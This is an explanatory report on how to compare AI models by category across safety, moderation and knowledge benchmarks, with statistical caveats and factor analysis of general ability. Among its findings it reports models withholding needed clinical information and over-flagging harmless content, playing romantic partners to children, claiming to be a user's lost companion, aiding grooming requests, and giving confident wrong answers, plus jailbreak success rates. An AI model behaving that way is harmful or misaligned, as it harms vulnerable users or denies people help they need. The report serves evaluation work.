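This correction can matter even for large gaps. In the invented table at the start of this report, Model B scored 85 on privacy and Model C scored 55. With 25 separate prompts for each model, a gap of 30 points or more would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. But four models and five categories give 30 comparisons, so the corrected threshold is 0.17%, and B's lead is not significant. With 100 prompts for each model, the same lead would easily be significant.

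But more prompts cannot make up for having too few categories or models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored results from six models on four safety tests and estimated how reliably a combined score would separate the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be anything from useless to very good.

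### How often researchers report uncertainty

Readers usually cannot make these checks from the published results. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover tests that companies released without a conference paper, so the figure may not apply to those tests.

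Even a published standard error assumes that the test items are a random sample of the items that matter. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose even some of their items, while 39.3% relied at least partly on easily available data. A standard error does not include the bias that nonrandom selection can introduce, and adding more items chosen the same way will not remove that bias.

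## Safety tests: which models fail on which harms

The scores and prompt counts published in several 2026 safety studies are enough to tell whether the models probably have different strengths or whether the top model fell short of ranking first in every category by only one or two prompts.

### One strong model and four uneven ones

The table gives the percentage of safe answers on each of the five language test sets in Ma and colleagues' study from January 2026.

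| Model | ALERT (broad risks) | Flames (Chinese-language values) | BBQ (social bias) | SORRY-Bench (refusal) | StrongREJECT (forbidden instructions) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.0 | 74.0 | 99.0 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 88.1 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 95.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 90.5 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 90.0 | 77.0 | 45.0 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 80.2 |
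| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 66.6 |

GPT-5.2 has the best mean. It ties for first on three of the five tests and comes second on the other two.

GPT-5.2's two second places could easily be due to chance. It scored one prompt out of 100 below Gemini 3 Pro on BBQ, and three out of 100 below Doubao 1.8, a ByteDance model, on ALERT, where the standard error of the gap is about 3 points. The table gives little reason to think that any of the other four models is safer than GPT-5.2 in any category. It also doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 leads in every category, because the ties could hide small gaps in either direction.

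Some of the differences among the other models are too large to dismiss. Doubao beat Qwen3-VL by 26 points on BBQ, while Qwen3-VL beat Doubao by almost 22 points on StrongREJECT. The BBQ gap is nearly four times its standard error, though the use of a Qwen model to filter out easy prompts may have widened it. Ma and colleagues report using 331 StrongREJECT prompts, but all five scores are multiples of 1/60, so they may come from only 60 prompts. Even then, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. Someone choosing between these two models would have to decide whether social bias or forbidden instructions mattered more.

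Whether any model is adequate depends on the minimum score required. At 75%, only GPT-5.2 passes all five tests, and at 80% no model does, because none scored above 79% on Flames. The Flames prompts had been filtered to remove the easy ones, so GPT-5.2's 79% does not mean that it would answer one in five ordinary Chinese prompts unsafely.

The results are similar for prompts that combine text with images. GPT-5.2 led on three of four tests by 8 to 11 points. On the fourth, which pairs harmless text with a harmless image to invite an unsafe answer, it scored 97.0% and Qwen3-VL scored 98.2%, a difference of about two of the 167 prompts.

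Ma and colleagues tried to get round the models' safeguards by applying 30 known attacks to each of 100 harmful requests. All four ways of scoring the results put the five models in the same order, with GPT-5.2 first. But GPT-5.2 withstood every attack on only 6 of the 100 requests, which is inadequate by any reasonable minimum. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had the lowest mean on the ordinary language tests, came second with 4, and Qwen3-VL and Doubao had none.

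More recent models also fail some of these tests. The testing company Gray Swan publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the chance that a single attack gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would mean a 51% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

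Ma and colleagues also built tests from a NIST risk framework, the EU's AI Act and Singapore's principles for AI in finance. GPT-5.2 scored highest on all three, with 98%, 90% and 83% respectively. But it scored only 67% on the narrower category of transparency, as did Gemini 3 Pro.

### Child safety

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children. Four of its 12 categories concern children who confide in a chatbot or become attached to it. The other eight concern people who might use a model to manipulate, deceive or exploit a child. Three judge models graded every answer, and the failure rate is the share graded unacceptable, averaged over three runs.

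| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% |

Claude Fable 5 has a large overall lead, but it may not lead in every category. It failed 26% of the prompts in which a child used the model in place of a therapist, 17% of those about emotional dependency and 10% of those about sexual blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6 failed mostly on technical requests, such as requests for software that works out where a photo was taken. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues single out its handling of emotional conversations, where it tended to name the unhealthy pattern instead of playing along. Opus 4.6 may therefore be safer than Fable 5 for a child who uses it in place of a therapist, even though it failed three times as often overall.

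Fable 5's overall failure rate of 2.3% makes these weaknesses look smaller because the categories differ in size. That rate amounts to 11 or 12 failures on 500 prompts. The five worst categories had failure rates of 26%, 17%, 10%, 7% and 7%, so if they were equally large, they could contain at most about 17 prompts each, compared with an average of 42 across all 12 categories. If every category counted equally, the overall rate would be at least 5.6%, more than twice the published figure.

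A 26% failure rate on 17 prompts would be only four or five failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 50%.

The other models differ more clearly in which harms they fail on. GPT-5.4 failed often on requests that could help someone exploit a child, including grooming, fraud and surveillance. Grok 4.1 Fast was especially weak in the four categories about children's own relationships with AI, where it readily played a romantic partner. GPT-5.5 was weak in both areas, with failure rates of 56% on prompts that treat the model as a person and 47% on one of the two grooming categories.

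The models' ranking also depends on whether a tester counts all failures or only severe ones. GPT-5.4 had by far the highest failure rate, but many of its failures were borderline, often a refusal followed by an alternative still somewhat useful for the original purpose. In an average run, 52 of its answers scored 4 or more on the judges' five-point severity scale, compared with 70 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 127 for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.4 would therefore rank as safer than both if only severe failures counted.

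All seven models failed the same three prompts in at least two of three runs. One came from a user grieving over a change in the chatbot's personality, another discouraged the model from suggesting outside help, and the third was a grooming request presented as a translation of teenage slang. Choosing a different model or combining several would not have helped with these prompts, but the failures varied in severity. Opus 4.6 told the grieving user that the earlier version had been no more real than the current one, and scored 1.7, exactly the cutoff for failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking claimed to be the lost companion, and scored a worse 4.0.

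These results call for some caution because Opus 4.6 was also one of the judges, with 70% of the weight in the final grade. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues estimated that the odds of a judge failing an answer were about 30% lower when the answer came from the judge's own model family. But when they removed Opus 4.6 from the panel, its failure rate was still relatively low and GPT-5.4's was still high.

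A program that replied to every prompt with a one-line refusal would have beaten all seven models, since the judges accepted 99.9% of such replies. *CAREBench* doesn't test for excessive refusal, leaving that to other tests.

### Harm from saying too little

A different model can rank safest when a test also counts the harm done by withholding help. *IatroBench* (2026) scores six models' clinical answers for harm by commission, such as dangerous advice, and harm by omission, which means leaving out something the patient needed. Higher scores are worse.

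Anthropic's Opus averaged 0.79 for omission and 0.16 for commission, while GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and 0.09 (lower is better). On these scores, a hospital mainly worried about dangerous advice would prefer GPT-5.2, while one worried about missed warnings would prefer Opus. The omission gap is much larger, but Opus did the grading, which may have favoured its own answers.

On average, all six models did more harm by omission than by commission. The worst omission score was 2.28, while no model scored above 0.61 for commission. A test for dangerous statements alone would therefore have missed most of the harm recorded here.

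### Risks drawn from regulation

*CAREBench* and *IatroBench* each cover one area of life, while *AIR-BENCH Live* covers 335 narrow risks in 43 categories. One model comes close to leading in all of them.

The study tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A judge model gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 overall because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores measure the filters, so we can't tell from them how the models would have answered or how many harmless requests the filters would also have blocked.

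Among the other 12 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in 30 of the 43 categories and tied for first in another 11. It scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro on advice in heavily regulated industries (0.42 to 0.56) and below Llama 3 8B on erotic content (0.50 to 0.56). Haiku 4.5 therefore matched or beat nine of its 11 rivals in every category, so a buyer who cared only about these scores could rule out those nine.

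The 0.06 gap on erotic content could easily be due to chance, and the 0.14 gap on regulated advice might be too. Each narrow risk has only two prompts, each in four languages, so a category with few narrow risks has few separate prompts.

But Haiku 4.5 is not adequate in every category. It scored only 0.21 on automated decision-making, though that tied for the highest score among the 12 models. A company that needed a higher score would have to add its own safeguard, whichever model it chose.

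Its 0.42 on regulated advice is harder to interpret, because a low score there means that a model gave advice in a field such as law or medicine, and people disagree about how often that is harmful. A refusal to give medical advice would earn full marks on *AIR-BENCH Live* but could count as harm by omission on *IatroBench*, so a model might not be able to lead on both.

Changing the prompts affected the middle of the ranking more than the top. Kimi K2 beat Grok 4.3 on English prompts from the 2024 version of the test (0.81 to 0.74) but lost to it on the new English prompts (0.62 to 0.72), which the test's creator meant to be more realistic. Haiku 4.5 ranked first among the unfiltered models on both sets, with 0.90 on the 2024 prompts and 0.91 on the new ones.

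The subject of a request may also matter less than its form. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) is a statistical audit of HarmBench, which sorts harmful requests into seven subject areas. It fitted several statistical models to language models' answers and tested how well each predicted answers not used in the fitting. A single safety score per language model predicted these answers poorly. Separate scores for standard requests, requests with background text and copyright requests did much better. Using separate scores for the seven subject areas instead brought at most a small further improvement, too little to justify the extra complexity.

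### African languages

Most models in *AIR-BENCH Live* did slightly worse across all four languages than in English alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found much larger drops in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba.

The prompts were based on situations specific to each country, such as local ethnic tensions, and native speakers checked them. Each situation had two safe prompts and two unsafe ones, so a model could not score well by refusing everything. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded 2,500 answers from each of ten models for safety, cultural understanding and language quality, in the African languages and in English translation.

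GPT-5.6 Luna came first on all six measures. Its safety score was 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. The runner-up, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 82.7 and 87.8. With 2,500 answers per model, gaps of 14 and 11 points are far too large to be sampling error. However, OpenAI made both GPT-5.6 Luna and the model that judged the answers, so bias in the judging may account for part of the lead.

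This is clear dominance across languages and aspects of quality, but not across kinds of harm. GPT-5.6 Luna could have the best overall safety score and still do worse than other models on election misinformation, for example.

Among the lower-ranked models, the order changed with the language. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which its developers adapted to African languages, scored 55.1 for safety in those languages, compared with 46.3 for Google's small Gemma 4 E4B. In English, Gemma scored higher, 82.2 to 77.4. A developer in Lagos who chose between the two by their English scores could pick the less safe one for Yoruba speakers.

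Some models failed to help with unsafe requests only because they could not write a coherent reply. Llama 3.1 8B's language score was 8.4 in the African languages, compared with 74.1 in English. Azime and colleagues call these failures "incidental non-assistance" and warn that counting them as refusals makes weak models look safer than they are. Better training in a language could also enable such a model to answer harmful requests that it had previously garbled.

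### Models that moderate

In the 18-language part of their study, Ma and colleagues tested how well the five models moderate content, not how safely they behave, though they included the results in their safety ranking. The models labelled prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and the researchers calculated F1 scores.

One of the two test sets, PolyGuardPrompt, covers general harms in 17 languages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for first on its prompts, with 0.85. On its responses, Qwen3-VL led with 0.79, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 0.76. GPT-5.2's small loss here is probably real, unlike its one-prompt loss on BBQ, because the set has about 29,000 responses and Qwen3-VL was ahead of it in all 17 languages.

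The other set, ML-Bench, tests whether text breaks rules based on the regulations of particular countries. GPT-5.2 led in all 13 languages. Its F1 averaged 0.84 on prompts, against 0.69 for Gemini, and 0.65 on responses, against 0.41 for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its F1 on responses was only 0.55 in Arabic and Hindi. Ma and colleagues built ML-Bench themselves and had not released it at the time, so outsiders could not check these results.

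Instead, companies often use a smaller model built for moderation, called a guard model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 2026 comparison, tested 14 of them on 79,331 items covering eight kinds of harm, including violence, harassment, self-harm and health misinformation. It ranks them by recall, the share of harmful items that a model flags.

The size of a guard model did not predict its quality. Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), had the highest recall, at 84.0%, while larger guard models, including a 12-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS Safeguard, missed up to 75% of the harmful items.

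If the minimum is 90% recall in every part of the test, none of the 14 models is adequate, because even Qwen Guard must have missed at least 16% of the harmful items in some part.

A model that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%, so high recall alone does not make a good moderator. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that one general-purpose model flagged 85% of harmless items, while another missed 54% of harmful ones. Overall accuracy can hide which of these opposite errors a model makes.

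How much false flags and missed posts matter depends on how common harmful content is. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky unsafe. Among 1,000 such posts, a model that flagged 85% of harmless items would wrongly flag about 827, while a model that missed 54% of harmful items would miss about 15 of the 27 unsafe ones. Neither result would be acceptable, but a platform that paid people to check every flag would find the false flags too expensive, while a service for suicidal teenagers might consider the missed posts worse.

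### Guard models against general ones

Dedicated guard models had fewer false alarms than general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*, but several missed more harm outside the areas they were designed to cover. ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which is unsurprising because its policy covers only four types of harm and BeaverTails covers many more. This would still be a serious problem for a company that installed ShieldGemma expecting it to catch them all.

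*GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guard models in several domains and also found that they specialised. Each model performed fairly consistently within a domain, as we would expect if the specialisation were real and not due to a lucky choice of prompts. Even if the models specialise, one could still perform best overall.

General-purpose models did better than the guard models in *AFRIGUARD*. Nearly half of the guard models had an average F1 of 53.1% or less when labelling prompts in African languages as safe or unsafe. Random guessing would score about 50%, since half the prompts were unsafe. The commercial general-purpose models, from companies such as OpenAI and Google, made far fewer errors on both safe and unsafe prompts.

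Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the other guard models tended to flag safe ones. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter version, another sign that a larger guard model is not necessarily safer.

Azime and colleagues asked models which of ten kinds of harm a prompt involved, and none of the existing models did well. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at about 59%. Many models scored lowest on systemic risk and ethical risk.

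Being good at recognising harmful prompts also did not guarantee safe answers. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was the best open model at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, with an F1 of 90.6%, but its own answers scored only 55.1 for safety in African languages, compared with 68.5 for Gemma 4 31B. A company might reasonably use AfriqueQwen to screen prompts and another model to answer them.

General-purpose models also did well as moderators of text, images and sound, taking two of the top three places in *Omni-UBench* (2026). OmniGuard-7B, the best of the specially trained guard models, scored 86.0 overall but 67.1 for safety, where the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 87.2. OmniGuard-7B's high overall score came from its utility and reliability, which include not flagging harmless material.

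The smaller general-purpose model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B also beat OmniGuard-7B on safety, scoring 80.3. But it scored only 34.5 for utility because it wrongly flagged a large share of harmless requests, and this over-flagging partly explains why it seemed good at detecting harm.

A small guard model can still compete with larger ones if it is trained for the specific task. Azime and colleagues trained a model with 270 million parameters on situations from across Africa, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. However, the same process produced the training and test prompts, so the model may do less well on prompts that real users write.

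## Knowledge tests: which models err in which subjects

Most of the safety tests above count a refusal as a success, but on a test of facts, declining to answer is better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one. A model's rank in a subject therefore depends on how many facts it gets right, how often it guesses, and how heavily the test maker penalises wrong guesses.

### How AA-Omniscience works

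*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models.

GPT-5 wrote the questions from facts in published sources, such as official documentation, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may favor GPT-5 and related models.

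The model being tested has no web search or other tools. Its instructions tell it to admit when it doesn't know, because that is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

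If c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of abstentions, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and is 0 for a model with as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, so it must have got about 31% wrong. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so they got about 39% and 49% of all the questions wrong. Grok 4's net score was therefore close to 0 and GPT-5's was about −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

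### The leaders in each domain

No model led in all six domains at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5.1 led in business. Jackson and colleagues advised people who need accurate facts to choose a model for their particular use rather than for its general performance. They noted that Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

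Some of these leads may have been due to chance. Claude 4.1 Opus's net score has a standard error of about 1 point over 6,000 questions, but about 2.6 points over 1,000, the average size of a domain. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two models on the same questions has a similar standard error, so a domain lead of less than about 5 points would not be statistically significant. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the three models that led the domains were also the only three with overall scores above 0. Their overall scores were therefore within 5 points of each other. Their gaps in individual domains could have been larger, but Jackson and colleagues published those scores only as a colour chart.

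Repeating the test ten times on a sample of models hardly changed the scores, but that does not remove the effect of chance on which questions were chosen.

We can't name the current leader in each domain. Artificial Analysis still presents the domain results as a colour chart, from red for the lowest score in a domain to green for the highest, and its written summary names leaders only for the whole test. We can't work out the domain leaders from the questions the company released at launch either. There were only 600, about 100 per domain, and Jackson and colleagues warn that domain results from such a small set are unreliable.

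### A different leader on each measure

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public. It added new questions, corrected faulty ones and switched to GPT-5.6 Luna for marking, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

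The table shows the leaders on each measure at four dates. The figures come from the launch results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page as of March 2026, its September page, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November.

| Date | Most correct answers | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 (39%) | Claude 4.1 Opus (5) | Claude 4.5 Haiku (26%) |
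| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (56%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) | Claude 4.5 Haiku (25%) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | GPT-6 Astra (44) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| November 2026 (version 1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 (68%) | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) | Gemini 4 Argon (4%) |

(The March entry for hallucination leaves out two older Claude models listed at 0%. One of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a rate of 48% at launch, so the zeros are probably missing data.)

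The model with the most correct answers did not have the highest net score on any of these dates, although the net scores were sometimes close. In September, Fable 5.1 was 1 point behind GPT-6 Astra, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In April 2026, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 also gave more correct answers than its peers but came third on net score with 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26).

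A model can greatly improve its net score by giving fewer wrong answers, even if it gets no more right. Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly and about 40% incorrectly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% correctly but only 22% incorrectly, which raised the net score from 16 to 33.

The choice of measure can matter even more among weaker models. In the March data, the open model gpt-oss-120B answered 22% of the questions correctly and 72% incorrectly, for a net score of about −50. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 17% correctly and 22% incorrectly, for a net score of about −4. Haiku was therefore a much better choice for anyone who could not check the answers, even though it got fewer right.

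The hallucination rate alone can be just as misleading, because it doesn't measure how many questions a model misses. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, led in September with a rate of 1%, but that figure doesn't show how many questions it answered correctly.

The differences between November's three leaders are too large to be sampling error. With 3,000 questions, the standard error is a little under 1 point for the share of correct answers and 1 to 1.5 points for the net score. Fable 5.1 beat Carbon by about 9 points on correct answers but trailed it by 8 on net score. Argon's hallucination rate was 7 points below Carbon's 11%, a gap that is also several times the standard error.

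Google had released the models with the best scores only to selected users, Carbon in late October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and Argon a month earlier (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The next-best net scores, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Fable 5.1, are too close to rank one model above the other.

### How the cost of a wrong answer changes the leader

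The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. We can change this assumption by subtracting k points for each wrong answer instead of 1:

adjusted score = % correct − k × % incorrect.

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 58.6% correctly and got 4.6% wrong. The table shows their adjusted scores for several values of k.

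| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 2 | 24 | 49 |

Fable 5.1 is ahead of Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon is ahead if the penalty is larger. The two models are level when 68 − 22k = 58.6 − 4.6k, where k is the penalty divided by the credit, which gives k = 0.54. Because the published figures are rounded, the crossing point could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.60. Near that point, the models are too close to separate, and Opus 5.5 may be about level with both.

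Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version of the test could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. With that change, Carbon's clear lead would become a near tie.

The right value of k depends on the use. A novelist who wants ideas for a historical setting and checks each fact before publishing loses only a little time to a wrong answer, so k is low and Fable 5.1 may be the better choice. A nurse who looks up a dose and acts on it could do serious harm, so k is high and Carbon is better. (These are scores for the whole test, and either model could be better or worse on questions about medicine.)

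It is better not to use a model at all if k, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one, is high enough. On questions as hard as these, Fable 5.1's adjusted score falls below 0 when k exceeds about 3, and Carbon's does when k exceeds about 13. The nurse might therefore need a more reliable source than either model.

Of the questions it did not get right, Argon answered a smaller share wrongly, but it also gave fewer right answers. Its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It would overtake Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were at least 3 times the credit for a right one.

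Artificial Analysis counts the share of correct answers and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model intelligence, and gives the share of correct answers twice as much weight. Carbon also scores higher than Fable 5.1 on that combination, because Fable 5.1's hallucination rate works out at about 69%.

### Small open models

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical scores for each subject, so we can check which leads are larger than chance would explain. It tested nine open models with 0.25 billion to 24 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading commercial models.

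The test has 1,080 questions. Of these, 867 come from public question sets and have a correct answer. The other 213 have no answer that anyone could know, such as a question about who painted a mural in an invented town hall. A model gets a point for answering an answerable question correctly or for saying that it doesn't know the answer to an unanswerable one. Wrong answers lose no points, so guessing on an answerable question can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

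The table gives the percentage of points that four of the models earned. "Multi-hop" questions require the model to combine several facts.

| Model | Commonsense | Trivia | Medicine | Multi-hop | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4 | 60.8 | 25.0 | 58.7 | 68.0 | 57.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 31.3 | 77.8 | 24.1 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 57.1 | 24.1 | 47.4 | 60.0 | 47.2 |
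| FLAN-T5-XL | 72.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 16.1 |

Qwen3.5-9B had the highest overall score but led only in medicine. Mistral led in trivia, multi-hop questions and science, and FLAN-T5-XL led in commonsense.

Most of these leads could be due to chance. Judging by the scores, each subject had between 212 and 225 questions, so FLAN-T5-XL beat Qwen3.5-9B by one question in commonsense, and Qwen3.5-9B led in medicine by two. Mistral led Qwen3.5-9B by four questions in science and 17 in multi-hop, and even the 17-question lead is less than twice its standard error. The overall gap between Mistral and Qwen3.5-9B is not significant either.

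Mistral's 17-point lead in trivia is nearly four times its standard error and remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 180 comparisons among nine models in five subjects. Qwen3.5-9B's 41-point lead over Mistral in commonsense is more than nine times its standard error. Together, these leads are strong evidence that the better of the two models changes with the subject, at least on this test. The overall ranking also depends on the commonsense questions. Without them, Mistral would lead Qwen3.5-9B by about 60% to 53%.

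But the commonsense gap may not reflect a difference in knowledge. If the unanswerable questions are spread evenly over the subjects, Mistral answered about 16% of the real commonsense questions correctly. The sample question that Meng and colleagues print has five options, so random guessing would get about 20%. Mistral may have given many answers in a form that the marking program did not accept, since an answer had to match one on a list. FLAN-T5-XL answered about 90% of the real commonsense questions correctly and almost none of those in medicine or science. Its training data may have included the commonsense questions, which come from a public set.

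The medical scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, which would account for about 43 of its 52 points in medicine. That would leave only about 9 correct answers to some 173 real medical questions. The questions themselves may be part of the reason. One printed example asks which condition is not seen in the liver of a chronic alcoholic, but lists no options. Many conditions would fit, but only chronic hepatitis is given as correct.

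The unanswerable questions have a different weakness. A simple program using only words and letter patterns could usually distinguish them from the answerable ones, so a model might decline them because of how they are worded.

The instructions also affected the scores. Llama-3-8B earned 35% of the points with the standard instructions and 44% with a shorter version that asked for the same four lines of output. That 9-point difference is three times the gap between the top two models.

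## How far one general ability explains scores in every category

The two best models in *Know2Guess* ranked in a different order depending on the subject, but their overall scores were close. When researchers compare models that differ more in strength, those that do well on one capability test usually do well on the others. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, rather than how safely it behaves. This correlation is the strongest evidence against giving much weight to each model's particular strengths.

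In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured how strongly scores on different benchmarks correlate, using a copy of Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard saved in July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. Four benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customer requests. The other eight include AA-Omniscience and tests of physics, scientific coding and following instructions. Zhu's main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79.

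### How to extract a general factor

Principal component analysis looks for a single number per model that captures as much as possible of the score matrix:

1. Put every column on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model on that test.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.
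3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component, and each model's value on it is an estimate of its general ability.
4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continue in the same way.

After the first step, each test has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K. In Zhu's data, the first component had a variance of 9.53, and 9.53 / 12 is 79.4% of the total. We can check that this is plausible. If every pair of tests had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be

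(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K,

which is 81% for twelve tests and a correlation of 0.79. If the tests had nothing in common, it would be 1/12, or 8%.

Even random scores produce a first component somewhat above that minimum, because some columns correlate by chance. Zhu therefore compared the results with random tables of the same size, a method called parallel analysis. In 95% of the random tables, the first component's variance was below 1.79, far less than the 9.53 in the real data. The real second component's variance was 0.91, less than the 1.57 that chance could easily produce. By this test, the data contain one general factor and no clear second one.

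A principal component mixes what the tests share with what is peculiar to each. Factor analysis separates the two:

standardised score = loading × general factor + specific part.

Each test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The specific part includes skills that only that test requires and sampling error. An analyst can add more factors, each with its own loadings. When Zhu used three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (the variance that the tests share). That figure leaves out the specific parts, so it is not directly comparable with the 79.4%.

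Neither method can establish what the general factor is. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which would make test scores correlate even if the tests required unrelated skills. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's first factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every test, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although a drop that size could be due to chance in a sample of 96.

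### What one number misses

Zhu also checked whether a single number was enough to predict a model's score on a test it had not yet taken. Zhu hid one of the four work benchmarks and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. Each prediction rule was fitted on four fifths of the configurations and tested on the remaining fifth, with each fifth serving once as the test group.

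The average alone explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. With the three factors, the average squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where guessing the average score every time would give an error of about 1. The factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to paid work.

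This small advantage appeared only with linear methods, which predict a score from a weighted sum. With tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by yes-or-no rules, the three factors predicted scores less accurately than the average did on all four work benchmarks. The tree-based methods were less accurate, so the linear results deserve more weight. They suggest that models differ in more than one ability, but that the additional abilities explain little of the difference in scores across the whole group.

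Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the idea of one ability further and gave each of 179 models a single capability number. They used 38 benchmarks and assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This let the researchers compare models that had taken different tests, which was necessary because they had only about a fifth of the possible scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variance.

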